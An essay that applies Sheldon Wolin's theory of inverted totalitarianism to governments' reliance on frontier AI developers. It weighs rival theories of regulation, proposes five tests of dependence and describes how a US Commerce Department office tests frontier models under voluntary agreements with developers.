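# Wolin's inverted totalitarianism and government dependence on frontier AI developers

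## What did Sheldon Wolin mean by inverted totalitarianism?

The American political theorist Sheldon Wolin (1922–2015) used the term "inverted totalitarianism" for a system in which corporate and state power combine and grow without clear limits while elections and constitutional forms remain. He thought the United States was becoming such a system. Wolin was concerned with large corporations in general, but a similar concern arises with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments depend on these companies even when trying to oversee them. To judge whether a model is dangerous, officials turn to safety evaluation, which means testing it for dangerous abilities or behaviour before or after its release. But the developer holds the model, knows how it was trained, and employs many of the people who understand it best. A government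 that wants to test, use or regulate the model therefore needs access, information and often advice from the firm it is supposed to supervise. This dependence raises the question of whether the oversight is still public or the firm has begun to share in governing.

### Wolin and his texts

Wolin grew up in Buffalo during the Depression and served as a bombardier in the Pacific during the Second World War. David Marcus, who interviewed him at length in the last year of his life, writes in Dissent's *Into the Cave* that the New Deal drew Wolin to the liberal administrative state. The war made him doubt it, because he had seen how easily its managers reduced questions of life and death to matters of data and technical proficiency. In *Politics and Vision* (1960), a history of Western political thought from Plato onwards, he criticised theorists for repeatedly trying to replace participation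 with some form of management. He was teaching at Berkeley in October 1964 when about three thousand students surrounded a police car to stop the arrest of an activist who had set up a political table on campus. Wolin helped organise the faculty who backed them.

His criticism of corporations took longer to form. Cane (2018), in *Sheldon Wolin and Democracy*, finds no thorough critique of capitalism in the 1960 book. In the 1980s, Wolin noticed that while Ronald Reagan promised small government and cut welfare, the state kept expanding its military and prisons, and privatisation entangled public and private power. He first called the result "the megastate".

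The later name dates from May 2003, shortly after the invasion of Iraq, when Wolin published *Inverted Totalitarianism* in The Nation. He argued that Americans watching a regime change abroad were missing one at home. He published a shorter newspaper essay that July and an expanded *Politics and Vision* in 2004. *Democracy Incorporated* (2008) was his last book and his only detailed treatment of totalitarianism. In it, he argued that a form of totalitarianism could evolve out of a supposedly strong democracy, whereas the classic kind had followed a failed one. He called this formulation "tentative, hypothetical", a caution that is easy to miss in the surrounding prose.

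Much of the book's evidence came from the George W. Bush administration, but Wolin did not expect Barack Obama's election to refute his argument. Soon after the inauguration, Common Dreams (2009) quoted his forecast that Obama meant well but had inherited too many constraints, and that "the corporate structure is not going to be challenged". Wolin explained why in a preface for the 2010 paperback, transcribed as *Democracy Inc* (2017), which distinguished mitigative change, which relieves a condition but leaves power where it was, from paradigmatic change, which recasts power relationships. A middle-class tax break is mitigative, while a single-payer health system is paradigmatic. He considered Obama's response to the financial crisis mitigative at best. The government worked through the banks to rescue them, and staffed its councils with veterans of finance. To rescue General Motors, it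 lent the company $50 billion, while the car workers' union used its pension fund to buy 17.5 per cent of the shares and promised not to strike. In return, the union received representation on the board, but its shares carried no voting rights.

Wolin's theory is hard to refute because it can accommodate both the sale of public functions and the public purchase of stakes in private firms. He first counted privatisation as evidence of an alliance between the state and business, then described public officials taking seats on the boards of rescued banks as giving that alliance legitimacy. One could also describe those board seats as the state disciplining business. Anyone who applies the theory should settle beforehand what would count against it.

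### The inversions

Wolin defined inverted totalitarianism through a set of contrasts with Nazi Germany. He started from a similarity, writing in The Nation that the American system shared with Nazism "the aspiration toward unlimited power and aggressive expansionism", but that its methods seemed upside down.

The most important reversal concerns business. Wolin wrote that big business was clearly subordinate to the regime under the Nazis, but that corporate power had become so predominant in American politics, above all in the Republican Party, that the roles had switched. The journalist Chris Hedges, who did much to popularise the theory, put the point in Wolin's words as "economics dominates politics" (Hedges 2009, *A warning of creeping totalitarianism in U.S*). Wolin's July 2003 essay, excerpted in the blog post *A Blast From the Past on Fascism*, explains how this could happen without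 a coup. Unlike the Nazis, who abolished parliamentary government, Americans kept an elected legislature, but lobbying and campaign contributions cut the connection between voters and their representatives. Voters then grew cynical and came to see opposition as futile.

This reverses the role of the public. The Nazis wanted a society in constant motion, enthusiastic for war and sacrifice, and they staged plebiscites with a typical turnout of 90 per cent or more. Wolin contrasted this with an American turnout of about half in a good year. The Nazi leisure programme, *Kraft durch Freude* (strength through joy), offered the masses a feeling of collective power, whereas Wolin thought Americans were given a feeling of collective weakness. His favourite illustration was Bush's message after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which he quoted as "Unite, consume and fly". A democratic leader in wartime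 would normally have asked citizens to contribute something.

Wolin held that the drive for total power in Nazi Germany came from ideology, in notions such as *Lebensraum*, the claim that the nation needed more living space. In the United States he located it in capitalism, and in the ever-expanding power that becomes available once firms integrate science and technology into their business. This part of the theory bears most directly on AI developers. In Wolin's account, companies can produce the drive by competing and gaining more power with each technical advance, without anyone believing in a doctrine of domination.

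Wolin also drew smaller contrasts with Nazism. In Weimar Germany, before the Nazis took power, totalitarian gangs controlled the streets and what democracy there was lay in the government, whereas Wolin thought that in the United States the streets were more democratic than the government. The Nazis controlled all public communication, but in the United States concentrated private ownership of the media could narrow the range of opinion without a censor. Government contracts, corporate funds and rich donors had similarly drawn university scholars into the system, with "no books burned, no refugee Einsteins." Inverted totalitarianism also had no equivalent of the Nazi dictator. Hess (2008), in *Book of the Week*, quotes Wolin's remark that "the leader is not the architect of the system but its product".

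### Managed democracy, Superpower and the missing citizen

Wolin uses the supporting term "managed democracy" for a system that keeps its elections and institutions but whose managers steer them so that they rarely threaten corporate or state power. Governments take their legitimacy from "elections that they have learned to control". The votes can be free and the counting honest, because the managers exert control earlier, over the choice of candidates and issues. *Chalmers Johnson on Our 'Managed Democracy'*, a long review by a scholar who attended Wolin's seminars in the 1950s, lists some of the techniques. Campaigns run all year until they bore people. Disputes over sexual abstinence or gay marriage divide voters and distract them from economic questions, and in Wolin's view nobody frames these disputes to be resolved. The main instrument is privatisation, which hands public functions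 to companies in the name of efficiency.

Wolin used "Superpower" to mean the expansive military and security side of the American state, which he described as "indeterminate, impatient with restraints, and careless of boundaries". He thought it logically incompatible with constitutional government. In The Nation, he argued that phrases such as "superpower democracy" ring false because a constitution limits power and a superpower surpasses those limits. *Democracy Incorporated* restates this as a conflict between two "imaginaries", roughly two pictures of what power is for. The constitutional imaginary prescribes how leaders may gain power and how others may hold them to account. In the power imaginary, leaders look for ways to expand what they can already do, usually in the name of a mission against a dangerous enemy. Communism was that enemy during the Cold War. Terrorism suited the role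 better because it had no fixed place or foreseeable end, so there was no limit to the power needed to fight it. Security policy is also the area where citizens have the least influence. Wolin thought it made no sense to ask how an ordinary person could participate substantively in imperial politics, much of which the executive conducts in secret.

Demobilisation is the process by which citizens come to feel politically powerless and stop taking part. Fear is one cause, and it is partly economic. Layoffs, shrinking pensions and threats to privatise Social Security leave people anxious and dependent, as do terror alerts. Wolin saw the resulting apathy as a form of support for the system: "Every apathetic citizen is a silent enlistee in the cause of inverted totalitarianism."

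Wolin's argument rests on a demanding idea of democracy. Beyond competitive elections and legal rights, he thought democracy required a *demos*, a body of citizens who vote, deliberate and hold public office themselves, and who can make power respond to their needs. He pointed out that no working man, ordinary farmer or shopkeeper had helped to write the US Constitution, and he thought the country had been "born with a bias against democracy". By Johnson's account, he regarded the New Deal as perhaps the only period in which a true demos ruled. He came to describe democracy as "fugitive", meaning that it emerges in episodes and then subsides. When Cane asked him about the word in 2015, he said he had not wanted to argue for the impossible, because most people work hard and would rather do something else with what leisure they have.

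This high standard makes the theory harder to use as a diagnosis. If Americans have almost never governed themselves in Wolin's sense, then low participation today is normal and offers little evidence of a new regime. Stronger support would come from a decision that citizens or their representatives could once influence and now cannot. Wolin gave more weight to such losses late in life. Cane observes that Wolin had been suspicious of the state and constitutional forms for decades, and began to value them properly once he believed they were disappearing.

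### The partnership between government and firm

The theory centres on what Wolin called a "symbiotic relationship". In the preface to *Democracy Incorporated*, he names the two parties as traditional government and the system of "private" governance represented by the modern business corporation. Private governance means rule-making, monitoring and sanctioning by firms or other private bodies. A large corporation does a good deal of all three to its workers, and often to its customers. The quotation marks around "private" are Wolin's, and he did not accept the word's implication that such governance is nobody else's affair.

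Wolin did not think the partners were equal. In the same passage he describes the political coming of age of corporate power, rather than joint decision-making between two parties who keep their separate identities. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage that Johnson quotes, he wrote that privatisation shows corporate power evolving into a political form, "an integral, even dominant partner with the state". His claim therefore has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, government and large firms draw power from each other and the firms become political actors. The stronger version adds that the firms are the dominant partner. If a government forced a major company to act against its interests, that would count against the stronger version but not the weaker one, because partners can depend on each other and still come into conflict.

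Wolin also did not see the state as shrinking. In his account, it gains from the arrangement in surveillance, policing and war, but loses its separateness. In a 2014 interview, which Yves introduced on the website Naked Capitalism, Hedges asked him why he had called the system "only in part a state-centered phenomenon". Wolin answered that so-called private institutions such as the media could work towards the same pacification that interested the government.

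### A system without a plan

Wolin insisted that nobody had designed inverted totalitarianism. He wrote that it emerged "imperceptibly, unpremeditatedly, and in seeming unbroken continuity with the nation's political traditions". The American system had no founding moment like those of Hitler and Mussolini, who led movements that set out to capture the state and boasted of it. Hess quotes Wolin's description of the system's origin as a "coalescence of unintended consequences" and contrasts him on this point with Noam Chomsky, whom Hess reads as a believer in American conspiracies.

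In the 2014 interview, Hedges suggested to Wolin that even people in power did not understand the deeper consequences of what they did, and Wolin agreed. He blamed the pace and difficulty of governing a complex society. Officials face one decision after another, and they are so busy keeping the government running that they have no time to ask where it is going. Each step looks reasonable, and none provokes a crisis that would force a debate about the overall change. There is also no accepted name under which to debate that change.

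Wolin was not entirely consistent about whether inverted totalitarianism is planned. In the 2003 essay he described a Republican Party "bent upon reconstituting the existing system" to favour the wealthy permanently, which sounds a lot like a plan. In the 2014 interview he said that the Koch brothers, two industrialists who gave heavily to conservative causes, had "literally bought" that party. The statements can be reconciled if particular people pursue particular schemes but no one intends the combined result. This is probably the best reading. If it is right, the pattern Wolin described could form around AI oversight even if officials, evaluators and engineers all acted in good faith. Evidence about their motives would therefore be of little use in detecting it, and researchers would need to examine who holds the information and who can refuse whom.

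### Is "totalitarianism" the right word?

Even sympathetic readers have hesitated over the name. Hess ends a favourable review by granting that the picture might seem "exaggerated and Orwellian". Marcus, writing in Dissent, admits that he struggled with Wolin's late work. He concludes that after *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org*, two 2010 court rulings that loosened limits on political spending, Americans lived, if not under inverted totalitarianism, then in "something close to it".

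An obvious objection to the word "totalitarianism" is that it hides the difference that matters most to people living under either kind of system. Totalitarian governments imprisoned and murdered their opponents, while citizens influenced by lobbyists and media owners can still vote the other way, publish a denunciation or go to court. Wolin, whose own attack on the American system was published by Princeton University Press, conceded the facts behind this objection. He wrote that the system allows free speech, keeps a legal opposition party and has no overt plan to suppress all dissent.

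Wolin anticipated the objection in the first essay, published in The Nation. He argued that Nazi terror was mostly not directed at the general population. Its purpose was to spread "a certain type of shadowy fear" that would help the regime manage everyone else. A system that makes citizens manageable through insecurity and resignation therefore serves the same purpose. Wolin was comparing the systems' aims, and he readily acknowledged that their methods differed. He did not use the word "totalitarianism" lightly. In a 2000 essay, he had listed being "a Jew during the era of the Holocaust" among his formative experiences.

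The reply is only partly convincing. It fits the German who kept quiet and was left alone, but not the people in the camps, whom the regime meant to destroy. Defining Nazi terror by its effect on bystanders leaves out most of what made it terror. Economic insecurity also differs from political fear, because a worker who dreads redundancy will dread it whatever she says about the government, whereas the Gestapo threatened dissenters. And the appeal to a common aim fits poorly with Wolin's claim that the American system arose without one. If nobody planned it, it is hard to say who aspires to total power. Wolin can be read more modestly, as describing a tendency towards unchecked power in institutions that grow and meet little resistance, though that is much less than totalitarianism. The paperback preface supports this reading with its references to "certain tendencies" and a "drift toward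 the system".

For Cane, the word "inverted" may be wrong as well as "totalitarianism". Wolin died before Donald Trump won the presidency, and Cane, writing in Trump's first term, finds mixed evidence for the theory. Trump's business interests clearly illustrated the merging of state and corporate power. But Trump was also a charismatic leader who roused crowds with an openly nationalist message and showed contempt for institutions. Under Wolin's theory, the leader should have been an interchangeable manager presiding over an apathetic public. Cane traces the error to Wolin's long-standing tendency to treat racism and nationalism as secondary to capital. Wolin even explained the mass imprisonment of black Americans more by a wish to neutralise likely dissidents than by "instinctive racism". Perhaps, Cane suggests, the new totalitarianism is "more classical, and less inverted" than Wolin suspected.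 In that case, a president who makes companies do what the government wants fits the older pattern, in which business takes orders from the state.

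## How does private governance absorb public authority, and what would show it?

Anyone who wants to know whether companies take orders from the state, or the state from companies, needs an account of how authority passes between them. Wolin left his in pieces across essays, interviews and his last book, among remarks on Hobbes, Iraq and television. As an argument, it has five premises and a conclusion:

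1. Governments hand public functions to private firms in the name of efficiency.
2. While the firms do the work, officials lose the skill and information they would need to do it themselves, or to judge how well the firms do it.
3. Outside experts who could supply that judgement come to depend on firms and government contracts for money and careers.
4. Firms lobby all the time, until legislators and officials treat their help with policy as a normal part of governing.
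5. Emergencies justify secrecy, which keeps courts, legislatures and the public from examining the arrangement.

Firms end up making decisions that bind the public. They act in the name of a government that can no longer make those decisions itself and that citizens cannot effectively correct.

The conclusion does not strictly follow. A government could hire contractors, listen to lobbyists and keep secrets, and still be in charge, so long as it could judge what the firms told it and take the work back if necessary. The argument therefore depends mainly on the loss of capacity. The other premises describe what causes that loss or what stops anyone from reversing it.

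### How well the premises hold up

Wolin was concerned with services such as prisons, where a company decides how to treat people whom the state has locked up, and no contract can settle all those decisions in advance. Defenders of privatisation answer that hiring a company does not give it authority. Their case is easier to make for a service like rubbish collection, where the city still sets the collection day and can hire another firm next year. Johnson quotes Wolin describing the aim of managed democracy as the "selective abdication of governmental responsibility for the well-being of the citizenry". A government with that aim is unlikely to watch its contractors closely.

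This premise needs amending for frontier AI, because governments never handed over the testing of frontier models. Developers were testing their own models before any government took much interest. Wolin's preface to *Democracy Incorporated* suggests an amendment. Early believers in progress, he wrote, assumed that politically accountable people would decide on large changes, but the corporations of the nineteenth century made change a private enterprise. On that view, a function can be public even if no public body has ever performed it. But governments usually begin to regulate an industry well after it starts selling products, as they did with cars and medicines, so a young industry testing its own products is normal and therefore weak evidence of symbiosis. The evidence would be stronger if government regulation never caught up with the industry.

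The claim that the state loses capacity can be reconciled with Wolin's claim that the state keeps growing if capacity is specific to particular tasks. A government may be able to invade Iraq or read its citizens' email and still employ nobody who can tell whether a developer ran the right tests. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) raises this possibility, suggesting that governments may struggle to keep up with private development and so leave critical choices to corporations.

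But governments can also build capacity, as they did when they created technical agencies for aviation and nuclear power almost from nothing once legislatures decided to fund them. Wolin's best answer would be that legislatures become less likely to fund such agencies as dependence deepens, because the officials who would have to argue for the money no longer know what capacity the government lacks. This is one of the easier parts of the theory to check because it predicts changes in budgets and staffing.

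The premise about experts rests on Wolin's account of universities absorbed by outside money, where top professors are now "made wealthy by the system". In The Nation he also included well-funded think tanks. One can object that money does not dictate findings, and that overseers may need industry experience. A testing body whose staff had never trained a large model would be independent but not very useful. Wolin also did not think the absorption was complete. The essayist Robert Anschuetz points to a passage late in the book about "counter-elites", including non-governmental organisations whose local work could provide "a crucial reality check" on national politics.

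A narrower claim survives, that funding and access influence which questions researchers ask. A researcher who needs a developer's permission to study its model will tend to propose studies the developer is likely to permit, even if nobody falsifies anything. To test this, one would look at what happens to researchers who publish unwelcome results, especially whether they keep their access.

Wolin's description of lobbying and campaign finance as "an institutionalized system of bribery" is easy to dispute. Lobbying is legal, the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, legislators learn from it, and trade unions and environmental groups do it too. It is also less effective than its cost suggests. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) tracked 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Defenders of the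 status quo had the big advantage. That finding still helps Wolin's argument, because in a field with few rules, an industry that wants few rules only has to prevent change.

Wolin also argued that lobbying reaches deep into government. *Democracy Incorporated* describes elections as producing "pliant legislators for lobbyists to shape", which means lobbyists' influence begins before any bill exists. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and asserts that corporations have lobbied to transform democratic institutions themselves for the sake of efficiency. If so, they are seeking a different kind of rule-maker as well as favourable rules. This is a much larger charge than ordinary lobbying, and supporting it requires evidence of which institution changed and at whose request.

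Secrecy is the premise where AI differs most from Wolin's own examples. He was writing about the Iraq War, which the government had justified by citing weapons that did not exist. He expected a democracy engaged in foreign wars to demand broader discretion in the name of "state secrets", and he thought American courts were "consistently deferential to the claims of national security". With a dangerous AI model, however, secrecy can protect people, because publishing exactly how the model helps someone make a pathogen would give every reader the method. The existence of secrets is therefore weak evidence for his premise. If a judge or a legislative committee with security clearance can review the secret material, there is still a public check on it. Wolin's premise holds where the developer knows the secret and the legislature does not.

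### Can the theory fail?

Privatisation and the public purchase of shares both fit the alliance Wolin described, and neither protest nor election results count against his theory. In a 2014 interview, he said that criticism now amounted at best to a mild rebuke, and at worst confirmed the system "by showing its open-mindedness about self-criticism". Coleman Fannin, in a review quoted by the bookseller Abbey's, concludes from the book that corporate-managed politics will survive "no matter which party holds Congress or the presidency". If obedience, dissent, privatisation, public share purchases and a victory for either party all fit the theory, it is hard to see what it rules out.

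An anonymous blogger who posted page-by-page notes on *Democracy Incorporated* makes the same complaint about a particular case. Wolin thought the General Motors rescue had made the car workers' union "a party to its own humiliation". The blogger thinks the union got a wonderful deal and that the bondholders were the ones humiliated. The blogger is no authority on industrial finance, but nothing in Wolin's theory would help settle the disagreement.

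Wolin accepted one kind of evidence against his theory, a paradigmatic change. He found none under Obama but thought such changes had happened before, for example under the New Deal. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), discussing the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, describes another, in which journalists and organised labour drove a political movement against the corporate titans of an earlier age. That movement led to more regulation, antitrust action and campaign finance reform. If citizens brought frontier developers under control in the same way, Wolin's theory would be wrong about those companies.

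Wolin judged each event after it had happened, by a standard that no ordinary reform could meet. Anything short of another New Deal fails that standard, so it is no help in telling a good regulator from a bad one. This objection succeeds against the theory as a whole, but not against narrower claims within it, such as claims about who holds the information, because evidence can refute those.

### Whose democracy was lost?

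Cane accuses Wolin of dwelling on loss and underrating modern rights and institutions. In the 1980s, Wolin celebrated an American tradition of local self-government dating to the seventeenth century as an alternative to Reagan's traditionalism. That tradition excluded most of the people living under it. Cane argues that any picture of "the people" taken whole from the past carries traces of white and male supremacy, and that many Americans have good reason to celebrate the loss of those parts of the past. Congress, the federal courts and federal agencies did much to end them, often against the wishes of local majorities.

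Public participation may be the wrong thing to measure in AI governance. Few airline passengers help regulate air safety, and the rest would gain little by doing so. An honest and competent agency of unelected specialists may protect people better than a town meeting would.

Wolin would have accepted some of this. In a passage Johnson quotes, Wolin lists how long black Americans, women and trade unionists had to wait for their rights. His closing list of remedies includes an independent judiciary and "the integrity of the independent regulatory agencies and of scientific advisory processes". Cane finds that he ended with what she calls a "polymorphous" idea of democracy, which allows for constitutional institutions alongside local deliberation and disruptive protest.

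The mechanism does not depend on a golden age, only on a decision that someone answerable to the public should be able to make but cannot. *Digital Domination* (2025) offers a more modest standard than Wolin's. It draws on republican theorists such as Philip Pettit, who hold that people are unfree when they live under power they cannot check, even if its holder treats them kindly. On this view, people need ways to hold algorithms and their developers accountable. A lawsuit or an appeal to a competent agency would count as control, even without mass participation. This standard is fairer for a modern state, and it makes it easier for Wolin's critics to prove him wrong.

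### Do corporations act as one?

Companies compete for customers, staff and contracts, and they want different laws, although Wolin writes of "corporate power" in the singular. A developer that sells access to a closed model and one that gives its model away will probably disagree about licensing. Competition also gives governments a choice of supplier. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts how, in February 2026, the US government banned Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to allow domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons beyond human control. Other developers, notably its main rival, OpenAI, quickly stepped forward. Forever Wars' *The Tech Oligarch's Republic* describes this clash as a departure from the older military-industrial complex, which for seven decades had been "a self-dealing partnership, not a dominance battle".

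A defender of Wolin can reply that rivalry between firms is part of the mechanism. Switching from one AI company to another also left the government no less dependent on them. This reply works for the weaker version of his theory, in which government and firms need each other, but not for the claim that corporations are the dominant partner. Firms can dominate together only when they want the same thing, and competing firms do so only on some issues. Anyone who asserts corporate dominance should therefore name the issue and check that the leading developers were on the same side of it.

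### Four rival explanations

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something an industry acquires from politicians in return for votes and funds. The state can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hamper substitutes or fix prices. A small industry with a lot at stake will organise to supply the votes and funds, while consumers are many and each loses too little to bother. Stigler therefore held that regulation of an industry is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

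Stigler tested his theory of regulatory capture on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where rail freight travelled longer distances and so lost less business to trucks. The theory predicts that the industry will gain something specific, often a barrier to entry, at the expense of rivals or customers, and that the rules will change if a better-organised group comes along.

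Capture in this sense may be too narrow a concept for the present case. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, Cohen (2025) argues that oligarchs use ordinary capture to protect the ways they enrich themselves, but that technology oligarchs in the United States are also working to rebuild the institutions of finance and public administration so that they can control them more directly. A Jotwell review of her article describes the result as moving "meaningful rulemaking into private hands". This outcome is close to the one Wolin describes, except that Cohen's oligarchs are pursuing it deliberately.

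In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom explained why governments defer to business even when nothing is bought. Companies decide how many jobs there are and what gets built. A government can forbid a company to do things but cannot easily order it to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Officials know they lose office when the economy does badly, so they give business what they think it needs, without having to be "bribed, duped, or pressured." Lindblom's theory predicts deference even where no one lobbies and even when officials are well informed, and more of it when investment might go elsewhere. Lindblom and Wolin disagree here, because if Lindblom is right, giving the government its own experts will not help much.

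Philippe Schmitter's *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974) defines corporatism as a system in which the state recognises or licenses a limited number of associations and gives each a monopoly on representing its sector. In return, the state gets some control over how they choose their leaders and what they demand. The term does not refer to business corporations. Membership is compulsory and the associations do not compete with one another, so a trade body that any developer can leave is not corporatist in Schmitter's sense. Schmitter distinguished a version that authoritarian states impose, as in Salazar's Portugal, from one that develops within democracies such as Sweden. Both involve a formal bargain and an association that can discipline its members, which the other theories do not predict.

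The most innocent explanation is lawful delegation, in which a legislature lets a private body do some public work under supervision. The US Supreme Court set limits on this in two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a law that let large producers and miners' representatives fix wages and hours for the rest of the trade. The court reasoned that competitors, unlike a public body, are not "presumptively disinterested". In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a later law under which boards of producers proposed prices and a public commission decided them. The court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund for telephone and internet services. A private company projects the fund's costs, and the regulator sets the charge. If delegation is the right description, the public body can reject the private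 body's work, has the means to know when it should, and enforces its rejections.

Wolin also worried that government would lack disinterestedness. He wrote in the preface that the result might be the worst of both worlds, with corporations and the state both serving themselves. He expected the state and the firms to both gain power while citizens lost it, which none of the other accounts includes. He also expected the arrangement to tighten from one government to the next, because each would inherit less ability to manage without the firms.

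### A regulator borrows a test result

The five accounts can be hard to tell apart, as an invented case shows. A regulator has to decide whether a developer may release a new model. The regulator has forty staff and no copy of the model. The developer sends the results of its own tests, which found that the model gives no significant help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. The regulator asks two questions, receives answers to both, adopts the results as its own finding and approves the release.

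Stigler would look for a bargain between the developer and the government. The developer might have asked for the testing rule, knowing that smaller rivals could not afford the tests. The governing party might have received donations, or senior officials might have expected jobs. If the rule burdened the developer and kept nobody out, he would have little to say about the case.

In Lindblom's account, a developer can influence a regulator without any bargain. Suppose the developer is choosing a country for its next data centre, and the regulator knows that the minister is aware of this. Even excellent staff might then notice a weakness in the tests of the developer's model and decide that it isn't worth a fight. It would be evidence of this influence if the regulator treated a similar model more strictly when it came from a firm with nothing to invest.

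Under corporatism, the developer would have submitted the results through an official association of developers, which had agreed on the tests with the government and could punish members for skipping them. The regulator would be relying more on the association's discipline than on the firm's honesty. Corporatism does not explain this case, in which a single developer writes directly to a regulator.

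A lawyer might find the approval unobjectionable because a statute requires the regulator to consider the developer's tests, lets it demand the model and repeat the tests, and allows a court to review the decision. Regulators in many fields also rely on data from the companies they regulate. But the lawyer would want to know whether this regulator has ever repeated a test and refused an approval. A long record without a refusal would be worrying but not conclusive.

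Wolin would say that the regulator used the developer's results because it had no alternative. Its best people had left for the developer, and its budget assumed that the developer would do the testing. The following year, it adopts the developer's method as the official standard. Meanwhile, the security services have begun to use the model, so other parts of the government have a reason not to press the developer too hard, and they classify the details of the tests. The public hears that the government has found the model safe. The approval alone doesn't establish any of these facts, so an investigator would have to establish each one separately.

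### The five tests

No published work appears to apply Wolin's theory to frontier AI developers. The nearest work uses other ideas. *Technofascism* (Coeckelbergh, 2026) compares the mechanisms of control that come with AI to historical fascism, the classic pattern that Wolin thought had been inverted. Hedges, who popularised Wolin's work, discusses AI with the historian Jill Lepore in the interview *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* (2026), but the theorist of totalitarianism they discuss is Hannah Arendt. Lepore's "artificial state", meaning government by machine, resembles Wolin's system in one respect, because she thinks it came about largely by accident, although she adds that a small number of company heads now want it.

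This application is therefore new. The five tests below, which are not Wolin's own, turn his premises and his rivals' disagreements with him into questions about a particular government and the developers it deals with.

| Test | Question | What would count against Wolin |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can the government learn what it needs without the firm's consent? | Officials obtain models and records over a developer's objection, and have staff who can interpret them. |
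| Veto | Can it stop a release? | The government blocks or delays a release that a leading developer wants, and the developer complies. |
| Authorship | Who drafts the rules? | Officials or legislators write binding rules, and the main provisions survive the developers' united opposition. |
| Exit | Can it do without the firm? | The government drops a developer and keeps doing the same work at a tolerable cost, without needing another developer on similar terms. |
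| Public control | Can citizens change the arrangement? | An election, lawsuit or campaign changes the terms against the wishes of both the developers and the officials in charge. |

The knowledge test comes from Wolin's premises about lost capacity and dependent experts, and it requires both access and understanding. A regulator would fail if it had a legal right to access a model but no staff able to examine it, or if it had a skilled team that tested only what a developer chose to send. The test also helps distinguish Wolin's account from Lindblom's, because a government that knows everything it needs to and still yields to developers fits Lindblom's better.

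The veto test bears on the claim that corporations are the dominant partner. An unused veto is hard to interpret. Developers may be holding back dangerous models because they expect a refusal, or the government may be afraid to refuse. Telling these apart would require finding a model that a developer changed or delayed because of what the regulator might do. A successful veto would not refute the weaker version of Wolin's theory. If a president used the veto to punish a company for its politics, that would be evidence against corporate dominance but not evidence of public control.

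Whose objections prevail in the final rule matters more for authorship than who wrote the first draft. Governments ordinarily consult industry, and a developer may sincerely want a strict rule, so evidence against Wolin has to involve provisions adopted over the developers' joint opposition. If only some developers opposed a provision, its adoption could be a win for their competitors rather than for the public. Developers can also become authors by default. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that no democratic body has the authority to determine the principles that govern how AI systems behave. Where that is true, a company can set those principles in its own document without lobbying anyone.

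In practice, testing the premise about privatisation means asking whether a government can stop relying on a particular company, and whether it can stop relying on the industry. The objection about competing firms addresses only the first question. A government that can replace Anthropic with OpenAI has some bargaining power over each, which counts against any claim that one company holds it captive. But it still relies on the industry. To show that it could leave, it would need public capacity, an openly available model that it can run itself, or the ability to do the job without such a model. The test should also be applied to particular tasks, because an office that can stop using a chatbot for its letters may have no substitute when it needs to find flaws in software.

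*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) provides the case for leaving public control off the list by calling it "simply delusional" to expect existing democratic institutions to keep the power of Big Tech and its AI in check. That is a prediction, and the antitrust and labour campaigns of the last century are reason enough to leave the question open. The test should be the modest republican one, which a court or an elected legislature can pass on citizens' behalf. A change that officials and developers agree between themselves would not pass, even if it benefited the public.

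A government that failed the tests of both knowledge and exit would be the best evidence for Wolin, because his argument depends on a government that can neither judge the firms nor stop relying on them. Failing only the authorship test would fit Stigler's account at least as well. If a government passed the tests of knowledge, exit and public control, Wolin's account would be wrong about it, even if developers spent heavily on lobbying. Wolin described a drift, so the direction of change also matters. A government that depends heavily on developers, but less than it did two years ago, is evidence against him.

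## Who tests frontier models for the US government, and on whose terms?

A small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests frontier models for the US government. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it its present name in 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), its tests focus on whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. CAISSI tests what developers have agreed to show it, so the terms of those agreements largely determine how the United States does on the knowledge test.

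### From two developers to five

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, promising the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for informing the public about the tests and that some frontier developers did not join them.

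Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the agency's evaluators had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST had renegotiated the two older agreements to match instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI Action Plan. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and evaluators can work in classified settings.

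Developers frequently give evaluators versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Few outsiders see these versions. Developers train their finished models to refuse dangerous requests, so an evaluator who asks one for help with a nerve agent mostly learns how well it refuses. Without the safeguards, the evaluator can find out what help the model can give, and therefore what a criminal would gain by bypassing them.

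If the evaluators find that a model could help an amateur make a weapon, they can tell the developer and warn other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists. NIST describes the hoped-for result as "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay the release or require a fix. Some of the 40 evaluations may well have led developers to change their models, but the public can't tell how often that happened, or whether a developer ever refused a change the evaluators wanted.

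### What the evaluators need from developers

CAISI cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. Meta, which trains large models, was not among the five developers in May 2026. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, officials can download and test it without permission, but by then it is too late to prevent the release. Congress and some federal agencies can subpoena a company's records, but records are a poor substitute for a model that evaluators can run.

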